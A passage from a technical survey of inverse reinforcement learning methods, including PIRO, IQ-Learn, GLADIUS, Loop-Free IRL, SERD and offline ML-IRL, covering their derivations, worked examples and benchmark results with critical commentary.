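- An adjustable coefficient μ replaces C. In the main experiments, the program multiplied μ by 1.5 when the reward changed by more than 0.75 and divided it by 1.5 when the reward changed by less than about 0.33.
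- The program measures the change as the square root of the summed squared differences over sampled state-action pairs, instead of the largest change anywhere.
- A limited number of soft actor-critic updates replaces exact planning.

None of these replacements preserves the guarantee, but the adjustable coefficient raised the average score on CartPole to 313.6, from 19.1 with the theoretical C.

It is unclear how much the penalty contributes in the main experiments, because the printed settings specify only one reward gradient step per iteration. At that step the new reward still equals the old one, so the penalty is zero and its gradient is undefined. Unless the code differs from the printed algorithm, the penalty cannot guide the update, which leaves PIRO close to ML-IRL. Their running times are also similar, at 96–178 seconds per iteration for PIRO and 93–166 for ML-IRL.

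Chen and colleagues compared PIRO with twelve baselines on five MuJoCo tasks and four tasks from Gym-Robotics, a collection of simulated robot problems. In the AntMaze tasks, a four-legged robot navigates a maze, and in the pen task, a robotic hand turns a pen. Each method received one expert trajectory of 700 to 1,000 state-action pairs, except in the pen task, where each received ten trajectories and 2,000 pairs. The table gives average true reward over five runs.

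| Task | Best other baseline | ML-IRL | PIRO | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,590 | 5,383 | 5,967 | 5,926 |
| Humanoid | 1,848 | 5,573 | 5,955 | 5,501 |
| Walker | 4,158 | 4,795 | 5,644 | 5,525 |
| Hopper | 3,536 | 3,316 | 3,362 | 3,633 |
| Half-Cheetah | 9,645 | 11,873 | 12,587 | 12,266 |
| AntMaze, small | 11.9 | 4.2 | 25.7 | 35.6 |
| AntMaze, medium | 3.4 | 0.9 | 9.4 | 26.9 |
| AntMaze, large | 3.4 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 11.5 |
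| Pen | 44 | −251 | 254 | 1,063 |

PIRO had the best score on every task except Hopper, and its relative lead was largest in the mazes. However, some baselines did far worse than in earlier work. f-IRL scored 980 on Ant and 470 on Humanoid, compared with 4,572 and 5,244 in the ML-IRL study, although both studies took their expert data for these tasks from the same source. Chen and colleagues standardised batch sizes and training steps, which may have disadvantaged some methods. Comparing PIRO with ML-IRL is more informative because ML-IRL performed well on all the MuJoCo tasks.

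Chen and colleagues call these results reward recovery, but the scores measure how well the trained policy performs. They tested reward recovery more directly on a 7 × 7 grid where the true reward was minus the distance to a target, and PIRO's reward map closely resembled the true one. They show the number of environment steps only in learning curves, without totals. They acknowledge that PIRO sometimes needs more steps than competing methods, for example on Half-Cheetah, and that collecting fresh trajectories for each update could limit its use where such data is expensive.

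They also modeled a group of zoo meerkats from twenty 12-minute videos. The state recorded an animal's zone and how many others were close or far away, and the 25 actions were 15 behaviours and moves to 10 zones. Nobody knows a meerkat's true reward, so the researchers compared how often real and simulated animals visited each zone. PIRO had the lowest error, followed by AIRL and IQ-Learn, which learns soft Q-values and derives the reward from them. The next state depends on the other meerkats' movements, but the researchers do not explain how they simulated those movements.

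### Starting the learner from expert states

ML-IRL and PIRO reduce the number of policy updates per reward function, but the learner may still need many attempts to find any reward. For example, a decision tree with two branches at every step has about 10¹⁵ leaves after 50 steps. If only one leaf has a reward, the learner has no information about which one it is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) proves that in the worst case, standard IRL needs a number of interactions proportional to |A|ᵀ to get within half the optimal value of the expert's performance, where |A| is the number of actions and T is the number of steps.

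The demonstrations show which states are worth visiting. One method, NRMM, picks a random time step and places the learner in a state the expert reached at that time. The learner tries a random action, then follows its current policy to the end. The results show which action works best in states along the expert's path, so the learner never has to search the rest of the tree.

Each iteration then needs on the order of T³|A|²/ε² interactions for an error of ε, multiplied by the log of the number of candidate policies and rewards. For T = 50, two actions and ε = 0.1, this is 50 million before the log factor, while the tree has about 10¹⁵ leaves. For T = 20, it is about 3 million, while the tree has only about 1 million leaves, so the bound guarantees a saving only in longer problems.

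A learner that practises only in the expert's states can compound its mistakes, just as a policy that copies recorded actions can. Its worst-case loss grows with T², whereas standard IRL's grows with T. Swamy and colleagues' FILTER addresses this by starting some attempts in expert states and the rest in the usual starting state.

With 25 demonstrations per task, FILTER learned faster than an improved version of GAIL in four of five environments. Starting half the attempts in expert states worked best for locomotion, while starting all of them there worked best in mazes, where finding the goal is harder. In the PIRO study, with one demonstration, FILTER scored near or below zero on Ant and Half-Cheetah. The moment-matching baseline without resets did too, so the resets were probably not the cause.

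These resets require a simulator that can start in any recorded state. A programmer can set a simulated robot's joint angles and speeds directly, but can't start a real robot in the middle of a fast turn. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) tests a substitute that first runs a behaviour-cloned policy to get near the expert's states, but it gave no observable benefit on Humanoid, where behaviour cloning performed poorly.

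### Mixing expert data into training

*Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) avoids special resets by training on both the learner's and the expert's transitions. It proves that the learner only has to do as well as the expert on average over the sequence of rewards that training produces, rather than find the optimal policy for each reward. If the reward updates also meet a standard condition for online learning, the resulting mixture of policies approaches the expert's performance under the true reward.

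The model-free algorithm, HyPE, fits its Q-function to both kinds of data, so the learner trains on good states before it can reach them itself. HyPER fits a transition model to both kinds of data and trains the policy with that model. Both algorithms needed fewer environment interactions than FILTER and IQ-Learn on simulated control tasks, but their theoretical guarantees are weaker than those for reset-based methods.

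Adding expert data to the learner's memory does not by itself remove the exploration problem. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a standard learner may still try every path in the tree, because it has no information that the unexplored ones are bad. The technique can still help in ordinary benchmarks. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) reports much faster training on MuJoCo tasks when the learner also uses the expert's recorded next action to estimate values.

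A policy as good as the expert's is enough for imitation, but it does not guarantee the right reward. The visit-count gradient can become zero even when planning with the learned reward would produce different behaviour, as can also happen when an inner loop stops early. Expert data can safely speed up ML-IRL or PIRO only if the policy still approaches the soft-optimal one.

All of these methods also need interaction with the environment or a simulator throughout training. Even HyPER's learned model depends on fresh data. Interaction causes wear on a robot and can cause accidents, and a simulator requires someone to have already modeled the dynamics. Zeng and colleagues name the need for online training as a limitation of ML-IRL, and later developed an offline version.

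## Learning soft values first and reading the reward off them

The methods so far choose a reward and then plan, or train a policy, to find out what behaviour it produces. The soft Bellman equation also works in the opposite direction. Moving one term to the other side gives

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s'), summing over next states s'

If a learner already has the soft Q-function, it can compute the reward with one subtraction for each state-action pair. The soft value function V is the log-sum-exp of Q over actions, and the demonstrations contain direct evidence about Q because the expert's choice probabilities are exp(Q − V). Learning Q first removes the inner loop, but the method still depends on the environment's dynamics because the subtraction needs the expected V of the next state.

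### From a minimax problem to a single function

The best-known method of this kind is IQ-Learn, short for inverse soft Q-learning. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, start from the minimax form of maximum entropy IRL, in which the reward maximises and the policy minimises

E_expert[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ) ] − (reward plus entropy that π collects) − (penalty on r)

Without the penalty, and with a soft-optimal policy, this is the log-likelihood that the earlier methods maximise. Three substitutions turn it into a problem about Q alone:

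1. For a fixed policy, each reward has exactly one soft Q-function and each Q-function has exactly one reward. The program can therefore write Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')] wherever r(s,a) appears.
2. The reward plus entropy that the policy collects is the value of the starting state, V(s₀).
3. For a fixed Q, the minimising policy is exp(Q − V). It gives each state the highest possible value, which is the log-sum-exp of Q.

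The result is an objective with no separate policy or reward:

J(Q) = E_expert[ Σ γᵗ φ(Q(sₜ,aₜ) − γE[V(sₜ₊₁)]) ] − V(s₀)

Here φ(r) is the reward minus its penalty. Most of the experiments use φ(r) = r − r²/(4α), where a larger α means a weaker penalty. With continuous actions, the log-sum-exp becomes an integral, so the method trains an explicit policy to approximate exp(Q − V).

Garg and colleagues prove that J is concave in Q, so it would have a single peak if the Q-values were stored in a table. J is not concave in a network's weights, as is also the case with a neural reward. Both the concavity in Q and the third substitution require φ to be increasing, but r − r²/(4α) decreases once r exceeds 2α. The argument therefore fails if the estimated rewards rise above 2α during training.

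In practice, estimating V(s₀) from starting states alone led to overfitting. The program instead sums V(s) − γV(s') over recorded transitions, which has the same expected value. The online version takes half of these transitions from the learner and half from the expert, while the offline version uses only the expert's. In the offline version most of the terms cancel, leaving

J(Q) = E_expert[ Σ γᵗ ( log π(aₜ|sₜ) − (Q(sₜ,aₜ) − γE[V(sₜ₊₁)])²/(4α) ) ]

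The first part is behaviour cloning, which needs no information about the environment. The transitions enter only through the penalty, which favours small rewards.

With a single demonstration per task, the online version came close to the expert on five MuJoCo locomotion tasks. On Humanoid it scored 5,227, compared with 5,313 for the expert, 645 for the best other method and 233 for GAIL. On Ant it scored 4,363, against the expert's 4,700. Learning from images with 20 demonstrations per Atari game, it matched the expert on Space Invaders and came close on Pong and Breakout. In the offline tests, one demonstration was enough to match the expert on Acrobot, where the task is to swing up a two-link pendulum.

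These results measure imitation. As evidence that the method also recovers the reward, Garg and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between the learned and true rewards on Hopper, measured in the training environment.

### A reward tied to its environment

Rewards that differ only by potential shaping have the same likelihood, so the penalty determines which of them IQ-Learn returns. Kang points out that the penalty favors small rewards and provides no evidence about what the expert wanted.

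In the earlier example with two doors, the left door leads to a room with a reward of 2 and the right door to a room with no reward, so maximizing the likelihood requires the total reward for going left to exceed the total for going right by 2. The likelihood does not determine how to divide each total between the door and the room. Without discounting, the sum of squared rewards is smallest when each door gets the same reward as its room. With a very weak penalty, IQ-Learn assigns about 0.12 each to the left door and its room, and about −0.88 each to the right door and its room.

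If we swap the rooms, going left earns 0.12 − 0.88 = −0.76, and going right earns −0.88 + 0.12 = −0.76. An agent with this reward chooses each door half the time, whereas an agent with the true reward would go right 88% of the time. Half of the learned preference is for the door itself, because that door always led to the good room in training. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards depend on the dynamics and that this prevents straightforward transfer. They also describe a variant with state-only rewards, which can learn from demonstrations without recorded actions.

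### The cost of seeing only one next state

Methods that learn Q often fit the Bellman equation by minimising a squared error. The equation contains the average of V over next states, but a recorded transition contains only one of them. Putting that single value in place of the average is harmless before squaring, because the errors average out. After squaring, they do not:

average of (r + γV(s') − Q)² = (r + γE[V(s')] − Q)² + γ² Var(V(s'))

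The first term on the right is the squared Bellman error, which the learner should minimise. The second is the double-sampling bias, so called because sampling two independent next states from the same state and action would remove it. The program could then multiply the two errors instead of squaring one. Offline data on continuous states almost never contain two such next states.

For example, suppose an action has no immediate reward and leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0. With γ = 0.9, the correct Q is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the Bellman error is zero. But the single-sample errors are 9 − 4.5 = 4.5 and 0 − 4.5 = −4.5, so the average squared error is 20.25. This equals the squared discount factor times the variance of V, or 0.81 × 25.

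If the two next values were fixed, the extra 20.25 would be a constant and the best Q would still be 4.5. But the learner estimates those values too, and it can lower the loss by moving them closer together. Suppose each next state has one action, with a known reward of 10 or 0, after which the episode ends. Minimising the total squared error over all three states, weighted by how often the agent visits them, gives values of about 7.8 and 2.2 instead of 10 and 0. More data would not remove this bias, because it comes from the loss itself.

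### Reading values from choice probabilities

Economists have a way of fixing the level of Q that avoids a preference for small rewards. It starts from a result that Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller published in 1993. Taking the difference between two log choice probabilities in the same state gives

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)

because V(s) cancels. An expert who picks a three times as often as b therefore has a Q-value for a that is ln 3, or 1.10, higher. This inversion determines all the differences within a state but leaves one unknown level per state.

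The missing level comes from the anchor action, the one action in each state whose reward economists assume they know, such as replacing a bus engine. Writing a₀ for the anchor, the value of a state must satisfy

V(s) = r(s,a₀) − log π(a₀|s) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a₀) V(s'), summing over next states s'

This equation is linear in V, contains no unknown reward and has exactly one bounded solution. Given this solution, Q(s,a) is V(s) + log π(a|s), and the reward is Q(s,a) minus the discounted expected V at the next state.

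The calculation is especially short when the anchor action ends the process. Suppose a customer can keep a subscription or cancel it, and canceling has a known payoff of zero. If she cancels 10% of the time in some state, then V = −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.303, and the Q-value of keeping is 2.303 + ln 0.9 ≈ 2.197. Keeping leads with equal probability to a state where she cancels 20% of the time, with value 1.609, or one where she cancels 5% of the time, with value 2.996. The average next value is therefore about 2.303, and with γ = 0.9, the reward for keeping is 2.197 − 0.9 × 2.303 ≈ 0.12.

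Finding V here required no transition probabilities, but computing the reward required averaging over both next states. Subtracting the value of a single observed next state instead gives a reward of 0.75 when the worse state follows and −0.50 when the better one does. IQ-Learn computes the reward of a recorded transition this way, so its rewards are correct on average, but a lucky outcome gets a lower reward than an unlucky one.

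Kang calls the anchor a normalisation and not a restriction, since some reward is consistent with the behaviour for any assumed payoff. That is accurate for fitting one environment. In the door example, however, each room has only one action, so the analyst must supply the rewards of both rooms. If she sets these and the right door's reward to zero, the left door gets the whole reward of 2, and the agent still goes left 88% of the time after the swap.

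### GLADIUS

*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025) combines the anchor with a correction for double sampling. Its algorithm, GLADIUS, trains one network to represent Q and another, ζ(s,a), to predict the average V of the next state.

For every recorded action, the loss for Q includes −log π(a|s), which fits the choice probabilities. When the recorded action is the anchor, the loss also includes

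(r(s,a₀) + γV(s') − Q(s,a₀))² − γ²(V(s') − ζ(s,a₀))²

If ζ is accurate, the term after the minus sign averages γ² Var(V(s')), which equals the bias. One next state is now enough because the V(s')² terms cancel when both squares are expanded. The rest is linear in V(s'), so it averages correctly. In the example with values of 10 and 0, ζ should be 5, and the corrected loss is 20.25 − 0.81 × 25 = 0 for either outcome.

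Training alternates between two gradient steps:

1. The program fits ζ(s,a) to the current V(s') by ordinary regression, using all recorded actions.
2. It updates Q to lower the loss above, with ζ held fixed.

The final reward is Q(s,a) − γζ(s,a), so the regression for ζ is used both to remove the bias and to compute the reward. An error of e in ζ makes the anchor's loss too low by γ²e² on average and shifts the reward by γe.

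The anchor term uses only the records in which the expert took the anchor action. If that action is replacing a bus engine, and operators do so in 1% of the recorded months, only about 100 of 10,000 records determine the level of Q. A soft-optimal expert takes every action sometimes, as the theory requires, but a rarely chosen anchor makes the estimate noisy.

Kang and colleagues prove convergence to the correct Q-function on the states the expert visits. Their proof uses the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the squared length of the gradient is at least proportional to the remaining gap in the loss, so training cannot stall at a poor solution. Rawat and Rust describe this as the first such guarantee for methods that minimise squared Bellman errors, and give error rates of 1/T for T updates and 1/N for N samples. The error in Q shrinks more slowly, at best as T^(−1/4) and N^(−1/2),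 so halving both parts of that error takes 16 times as many updates and four times as much data.

The condition in the proof conflicts with the correction. As Kang states it, training must be able to adjust each network's outputs at all the data points independently. When states are continuous, a state-action pair usually occurs only once, and a ζ network that flexible can fit the single observed V(s') perfectly. V(s') − ζ(s,a) is then zero, so the program subtracts nothing and the loss is biased again. The correction works when the same pairs recur in the data, or when a smaller network or early stopping makes ζ average over similar pairs.

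The experiments simulate Rust's bus-engine problem, including a version with a very large state space. Kang and colleagues report that GLADIUS matched or outperformed existing methods. They acknowledge that behaviour cloning is the better choice when imitation is the only goal, since it solves an easier problem.

One objection to IQ-Learn is that its Q may not satisfy the Bellman equation, which would make a reward computed from that Q invalid. Kang's later lecture note describes the problem more accurately. Every Q satisfies the equation for the reward computed from it, but the demonstrations are consistent with many pairs of Q and reward.

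### Slopes from a diffusion policy

GLADIUS requires a finite set of actions and a known payoff. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, some of whom also developed PIRO, address continuous actions without a known payoff in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026). Their method, Loop-Free IRL, trains each network on the outputs of earlier, fully trained networks, which it never updates again.

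The method begins with a diffusion policy, a network that generates actions by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. The network is trained to predict the noise that has been added to the expert's actions. Suitably rescaled, this prediction estimates the slope of log π(a|s) with respect to the action. Since log π = Q − V and V does not depend on the action, this is also the slope of Q. For example, if the expert's action in some state follows a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, the slope at action a is 2 − a, so Q is −(a − 2)²/2 plus an unknown constant.

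Three stages follow:

1. The program trains a Q-network to match these slopes, then fits V to that network.
2. It learns an offset b(s), which it adds to both Q and V to replace the unknown constant, and then fits V again.
3. It trains a reward network to predict Q(s,a) − γV(s') for each recorded transition.

The first stage has an extra term that requires the expert's action to have a Q-value at least 1 higher than those of slightly altered actions. This requirement does not fit the maximum entropy model. In the normal example, the expert may choose an action of 3, whose Q-value is 0.375 lower than that of 2.5, so an exact Q-function would violate the margin. Results were also sensitive to the margin's size. In the simplest maze, a policy trained on the learned reward succeeded 98% of the time with a margin of 1, but 57% with 0.5 and 61% with 2.

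The second stage chooses the offset mainly by minimising the squared reward, and sets Q to zero in absorbing states. The squared term selects a small reward, as IQ-Learn's penalty does. Chen and colleagues describe this stage as enforcing consistency with the dynamics, but any offset gives a reward consistent with the Bellman equation. In the two-door example, with no further penalty on the offset itself, the second stage would split the reward equally between each door and its room, and the agent would again be indifferent after the swap.

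The method also needs transitions from a reference policy, such as one that acts at random, in addition to demonstrations. It fits V, the offset and the reward partly on these transitions. Training is offline, but someone has to run the reference policy in the environment beforehand.

### Reward quality and running times

Chen and colleagues tested the method on three simulated mazes, a robot arm in a kitchen with four subtasks, a robotic hand that turns a pen, and Push-T, in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. They used 2,000 demonstrations for each maze, 200 each for the pen and Push-T, and 19 for the kitchen.

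For the mazes and the kitchen, they trained a new policy on each learned reward in the original environment. With the default settings, policies trained on Loop-Free IRL's reward succeeded 98%, 39% and 31% of the time in the small, medium and large mazes. They report that this was competitive with the best baselines. The reward was still far less useful in the larger mazes.

They also compared learned and true rewards on the same states and actions. Loop-Free IRL had an average correlation of 0.77 over the six tasks and the highest correlation on five of them. The averages for ML-IRL, AIRL and IQ-Learn were 0.69, 0.66 and 0.53. IQ-Learn's average is far below the 0.99 that Garg and colleagues found on Hopper, so a high correlation on one task is weak evidence of a high correlation on others. Correlation is also an imperfect test, because potential shaping can change it without changing the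 optimal policy.

Removing the offset made the results worse on every task. Since the offset only adds potential shaping, the drop probably comes from approximation errors or from rewards that are harder to train on.

The running times below are in hours. DRAIL is an adversarial method with a diffusion model in its discriminator, and CLARE is an offline method that fits a transition model. The speedup compares the fastest baseline's time with Loop-Free IRL's time, including the time to train the diffusion policy.

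| Task | Fastest baseline | IQ-Learn | Loop-Free IRL, ready-made diffusion policy | Loop-Free IRL, full training | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 1.38 (AIRL) | 6.88 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 3.2 |
| Medium maze | 2.65 (DRAIL) | 10.10 | 0.77 | 1.07 | 2.5 |
| Large maze | 3.05 (DRAIL) | 10.88 | 1.42 | 1.80 | 1.7 |
| Kitchen | 3.33 (DRAIL) | 13.72 | 1.52 | 1.87 | 1.8 |
| Push-T | 1.57 (AIRL) | 8.55 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 2.5 |
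| Pen | 3.79 (CLARE) | 14.88 | 1.18 | 1.71 | 2.2 |

The claimed speedup of two to three times is therefore about right, though it is rounded up on two tasks. However, the researchers gave every method the same number of steps, so the table does not show how long each took to reach a given quality. AIRL and IQ-Learn also produce a trained policy, while Loop-Free IRL produces only a reward. Anyone who wants to act on that reward still has to train a policy, which may take up much of the time saved.

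### Which steps still depend on the transitions

None of the three methods needs a table of transition probabilities, but all of them use recorded next states. Randomness in the environment's transitions affects them at different steps.

In offline IQ-Learn, fitting the choice probabilities does not involve the transitions, but the penalty does. When the data contain only one next state for each state-action pair, the squared term has to use that state's V instead of the average over possible next states, which adds γ² Var(V(s')) to the penalty. If the penalty is weak, the likelihood roughly preserves the action preferences, and the bias mainly makes the values of possible next states more similar, which moves reward from one step to another. A stronger penalty can distort the preferences too. Computing the reward for a state and action from the learned values also requires averaging V over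 next states, which Garg and colleagues propose to sample from the environment or a dynamics model.

GLADIUS uses next states in the anchor's Bellman error and in the regression for ζ. When transitions are random, its accuracy depends on how well ζ predicts the average next-state value. When they are deterministic, the correction is zero and GLADIUS can skip ζ, because the observed next state already gives the right value.

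The first stage of Loop-Free IRL uses only states and actions, so randomness in the transitions does not bias it. The second stage squares a quantity that contains a single next state and applies no correction, so the double-sampling bias returns. This bias affects only the offsets, because the slopes of Q are already fixed. The third stage avoids the bias because Q and V no longer change and ordinary regression averages over next states. In the subscription example, it would average 0.75 and −0.50 to get the correct 0.12. However, the program clips extreme values before averaging, which can shift the result. The benchmark tasks have almost no randomness in their physics, so the experiments do not show how large these errors become.

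If only the reward changes after training, for example because a firm offers a discount, Kang and colleagues suggest adding the change to the learned rewards and running an offline reinforcement learning algorithm on the recorded transitions. If the transitions change, the recorded data no longer show what follows an action. They accept that the analyst must then estimate a transition model, adjust it for the change and plan with it.

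## Offline IRL with a learned transition model

Sometimes an analyst has recorded data but neither a simulator nor a transition model. The radar study estimated the model from the demonstrations alone, which contain little information about actions the expert avoids. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016) fills part of this gap with information from the expert's choices. Later methods add recordings from less skilled agents and discourage plans that rely on poorly known parts of the model.

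### What choices reveal about transitions

Suppose an expert always walks around a forest to reach a goal on the other side. No recorded step enters the forest, so counting transitions gives no information about it. But if the expert wants to arrive quickly, the detour suggests that progress through the forest is unreliable.

Recent work on trained agents supports the idea that behaviour contains information about dynamics. *General agents contain world models* (2025) recovers a predictive model of the environment from an agent's policy. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) extracts one from an agent that had learned to move a simulated arm to target positions. Policies trained only inside the extracted model were close to optimal at reaching target velocities, which the original training did not include. However, this method needs the agent's rewards and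 Q-values, which are unknown in IRL.

In the example with two terminal states, let p be the unknown probability that action a leads to state 1. The log-odds of choosing a over b are p(r₁ − r₂). If an expert chooses action a 75% of the time, this product must be ln 3, or about 1.10. If the reward gap r₁ − r₂ is known to be 1.37, p must be 0.8, even if nobody recorded where a led. If the gap is unknown, p = 0.4 with a gap of 2.75 fits the choices equally well.

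*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the same problem in larger state spaces. To make the expert's actions more probable, the learner both raises their rewards and changes the model so that these actions lead to better states. Without regularisation, it cannot distinguish a high reward from falsely optimistic dynamics.

### The joint gradient

Herman's group calls its method SERD, for simultaneous estimation of rewards and dynamics. It maximises the log-likelihood of the recorded choices and the recorded next states together:

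L(θ) = Σ [ log π(aₜ|sₜ) + log P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) ], summing over recorded steps

With a known transition model, the second term is a constant. In SERD, the transition parameters affect both terms if the expert planned with the true transition probabilities. The general formulation also allows the expert to have inaccurate beliefs about the transitions, but the experiments assume the beliefs are accurate.

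The gradient of the second term depends only on the form of the transition model. For the first, SERD differentiates the soft Bellman equations with respect to each parameter:

∂Q(s,a) = ∂r(s,a) + γ Σ ∂P(s'|s,a) V(s') + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) ∂V(s'), summing over next states s'

The middle term is the only addition to the derivative equations for a known model. It acts like a reward change equal to the discounted change in the expected next value. As before, ∂V is the policy's average of ∂Q, and the gradient for a recorded choice is ∂Q − ∂V.

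Suppose the reward gap in the example is already correct at 1.37 but the current estimate of p is 0.5. The learner then picks a with probability 0.67. Per demonstration, the choices contribute 0.12 to the gradient for p and the recorded outcomes contribute 0.90, so both move the estimate towards 0.8. The choices also contribute 0.04 to the gradient for the reward gap, which pushes the gap above its correct value until the estimate of p improves.

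Herman and colleagues report that solving the derivative equations directly takes on the order of N(|S||A|)³ operations for N parameters. They also prove that repeated sweeps converge, with each sweep taking on the order of N(|S||A|)² operations. The adjoint method would avoid most of this computation, because the new term enters the equations in the same place as a reward.

### Forest and open ground

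Herman's group tested SERD on a grid laid over a satellite image. On open ground, a move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went to one side. In the forest, it succeeded with probability 0.3 and otherwise ended at random in one of the other cells within reach, including the current one. The reward was linear in two features, the cell's brightness and whether it was the goal, so it favoured roads. SERD estimated 45 transition parameters, one for each of five outcomes in nine combinations of action and terrain.

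The baselines were maximum causal entropy IRL with a transition table estimated from the demonstrations, and relative entropy IRL. SERD assigned new demonstrations a higher probability than either baseline did, and the difference was statistically significant with more than three training demonstrations. Its transition estimates were also more accurate. Relative entropy IRL did worst, probably because it treats random transitions the same way as the 2008 form of maximum entropy IRL.

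The researchers then applied the learned rewards and transition models to a second satellite image. SERD again predicted the expert's behavior best, but its advantage was statistically significant only with more than 12 demonstrations.

These tests suit joint estimation well because the model has few parameters to fit. The same few transition probabilities apply across the whole map, so a step on one patch of forest is informative about every other patch, and only two reward weights are fitted to the choices alongside them. With a neural reward and a separate transition distribution for every state, errors in the reward could far more easily be offset by errors in the transitions, and vice versa.

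### Planning inside a fitted model

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, avoid that competition by fitting the transition model first and then leaving it unchanged. Their method, offline ML-IRL, extends single-loop ML-IRL to fixed data. It uses transitions from any source to fit a model P̂, and expert demonstrations to fit the reward. The objective has two levels:

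- The outer level chooses reward weights θ to maximise E_expert[ Σ γᵗ log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) ].
- The inner level chooses π_θ to maximise the expected discounted sum of r(s,a) + U(s,a) + entropy inside P̂.

U is a penalty for uncertainty in the model. The algorithm trains several networks that each predict a Gaussian distribution over the next state. One version of U is minus the size of the largest predicted covariance matrix. This measure is imperfect because a network can predict a wide spread even where data are plentiful, if the environment is random there.

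Each iteration follows the steps of online ML-IRL, except that the program improves the policy for r + U and simulates the learner's trajectory inside P̂. In the experiments, the policy trained for 20 simulated episodes before each reward update. The reward network had two hidden layers of 256 units.

The penalty U also affects which reward the learner infers from the expert's behaviour. Suppose the expert avoids a dangerous shortcut that is missing from the data, and the model wrongly predicts that it is safe. Without U, the learned reward must make the shortcut unattractive, but with U, the penalty can do so instead. However, U reflects the analyst's uncertainty, not the expert's, and an expert who knew the shortcut well and disliked it would produce the same data. The policy depends on r and U only through their sum, so a flexible reward can also learn to cancel the penalty.

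### How a one-step error accumulates

Suppose an expert always stays on a road, but the learned model predicts a 1% chance of sliding off at every step, with no way back. If the learner copies the expert perfectly inside this model, 63% of its simulated trajectories will have left the road after 100 steps. With γ = 0.99, about half of its discounted visits are off the road, compared with 8% with γ = 0.9. In general, a one-step model error of at most ε in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any event) can change the normalised visitation frequencies by up to γε/(1 − γ).

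The policy accumulates errors too, because each soft value depends on later values that are also wrong. The soft Q-values can be off by up to γεR/(1 − γ), where R is the difference between the highest and lowest soft value and can grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ).

Both errors can affect offline ML-IRL because it compares the expert's real visits with the learner's simulated ones. In the two-state example, suppose the model's probability of reaching state 1 after action a is 0.7 instead of 0.8, and there is no penalty. The policy error alone would change the fitted reward gap from 1.37 to ln 3 / 0.7 = 1.57. Differentiating the log-probabilities of the recorded choices, as SERD does, also gives 1.57 if the model is held fixed.

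Comparing state visits gives a much larger error. The expert reaches state 1 in 60% of real trials. To match that in the model, the learner has to pick action a 86% of the time, which requires a reward gap of 2.56. If the model's probability of reaching state 1 after action a were 0.6 or lower, no finite gap would be enough, and training would keep increasing the gap.

Zeng and colleagues derive the general size of this discrepancy. Let L be the outer objective and L̂ the surrogate whose gradient is the difference in visits. Then

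L − L̂ = γ/(1 − γ) · E_expert[ Σ V(s') (P̂(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,a)) ], summing over next states s'

where the expectation is over the expert's normalised visits. They bound its size by γC/(1 − γ) times the model's average error on those visits, where the error is the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The constant C is the sum of the largest reward, the largest penalty and log |A|, divided by 1 − γ. With rewards and penalties of at most 1, five actions and γ = 0.99, the multiplier is about 36,000.

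### What data coverage guarantees

The bound involves only state-action pairs that the expert visits, so Zeng and colleagues conclude that the transition data need not cover other pairs. In a finite problem with enough samples of every expert-visited pair, the reward that maximises L̂ achieves a value of L within ε of the maximum. The required number of samples grows with 1/ε² and (1 − γ)⁻⁴. For the same ε, moving from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 multiplies this number by about 12,000.

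This guarantee is limited because L itself uses a policy planned inside the learned model. Errors away from the expert's path affect both L and L̂, so comparing the two does not reveal them, but they can still distort the reward. In the shortcut example, a reward that wrongly penalises the shortcut might predict the expert's choices perfectly. The theorem therefore supports imitation of the expert but does not establish that the learned reward is the true one.

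The convergence theorem gives the same rate as the theorem for online ML-IRL, under the same conditions but with P̂ in place of the real environment. It also allows for errors in the estimated Q-values, which limit how small the policy error and the gradient can become.

For a linear reward, the surrogate L̂ is concave, so any point where its gradient is zero is a global maximum. It is concave for the same reason as with a known model, since the penalty only adds a constant to each policy's score. Zeng and colleagues instead say that the problem is not concave and prove the result about global maxima through a saddle-point argument.

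### Scores on locomotion data

The experiments used D4RL, a collection of recorded data for offline reinforcement learning. The "medium" transitions came from a partly trained policy, and the "medium-expert" data added a million transitions from an expert-level policy. The table gives returns averaged over six seeds, with 5,000 expert transitions as demonstrations. ValueDICE is an imitation method that matches visitation frequencies without a transition model.

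| Transition data and task | Offline ML-IRL | Behaviour cloning | ValueDICE | CLARE | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, Hopper | 2,453 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 3,015 | 3,512 |
| Medium, Half-Cheetah | 7,641 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 841 | 12,175 |
| Medium, Walker | 3,989 | 2,329 | 3,191 | 237 | 5,384 |
| Medium-expert, Hopper | 3,347 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 3,350 | 3,512 |
| Medium-expert, Half-Cheetah | 11,231 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 623 | 12,175 |
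| Medium-expert, Walker | 4,201 | 2,329 | 3,191 | 960 | 5,384 |

Offline ML-IRL had a large lead on Half-Cheetah and Walker but not on Hopper. On Hopper with medium data, it scored 20% below ValueDICE, and the gap widened to 29% with 10,000 expert transitions. Zeng and colleagues nevertheless describe the gaps as small where their method did not come first.

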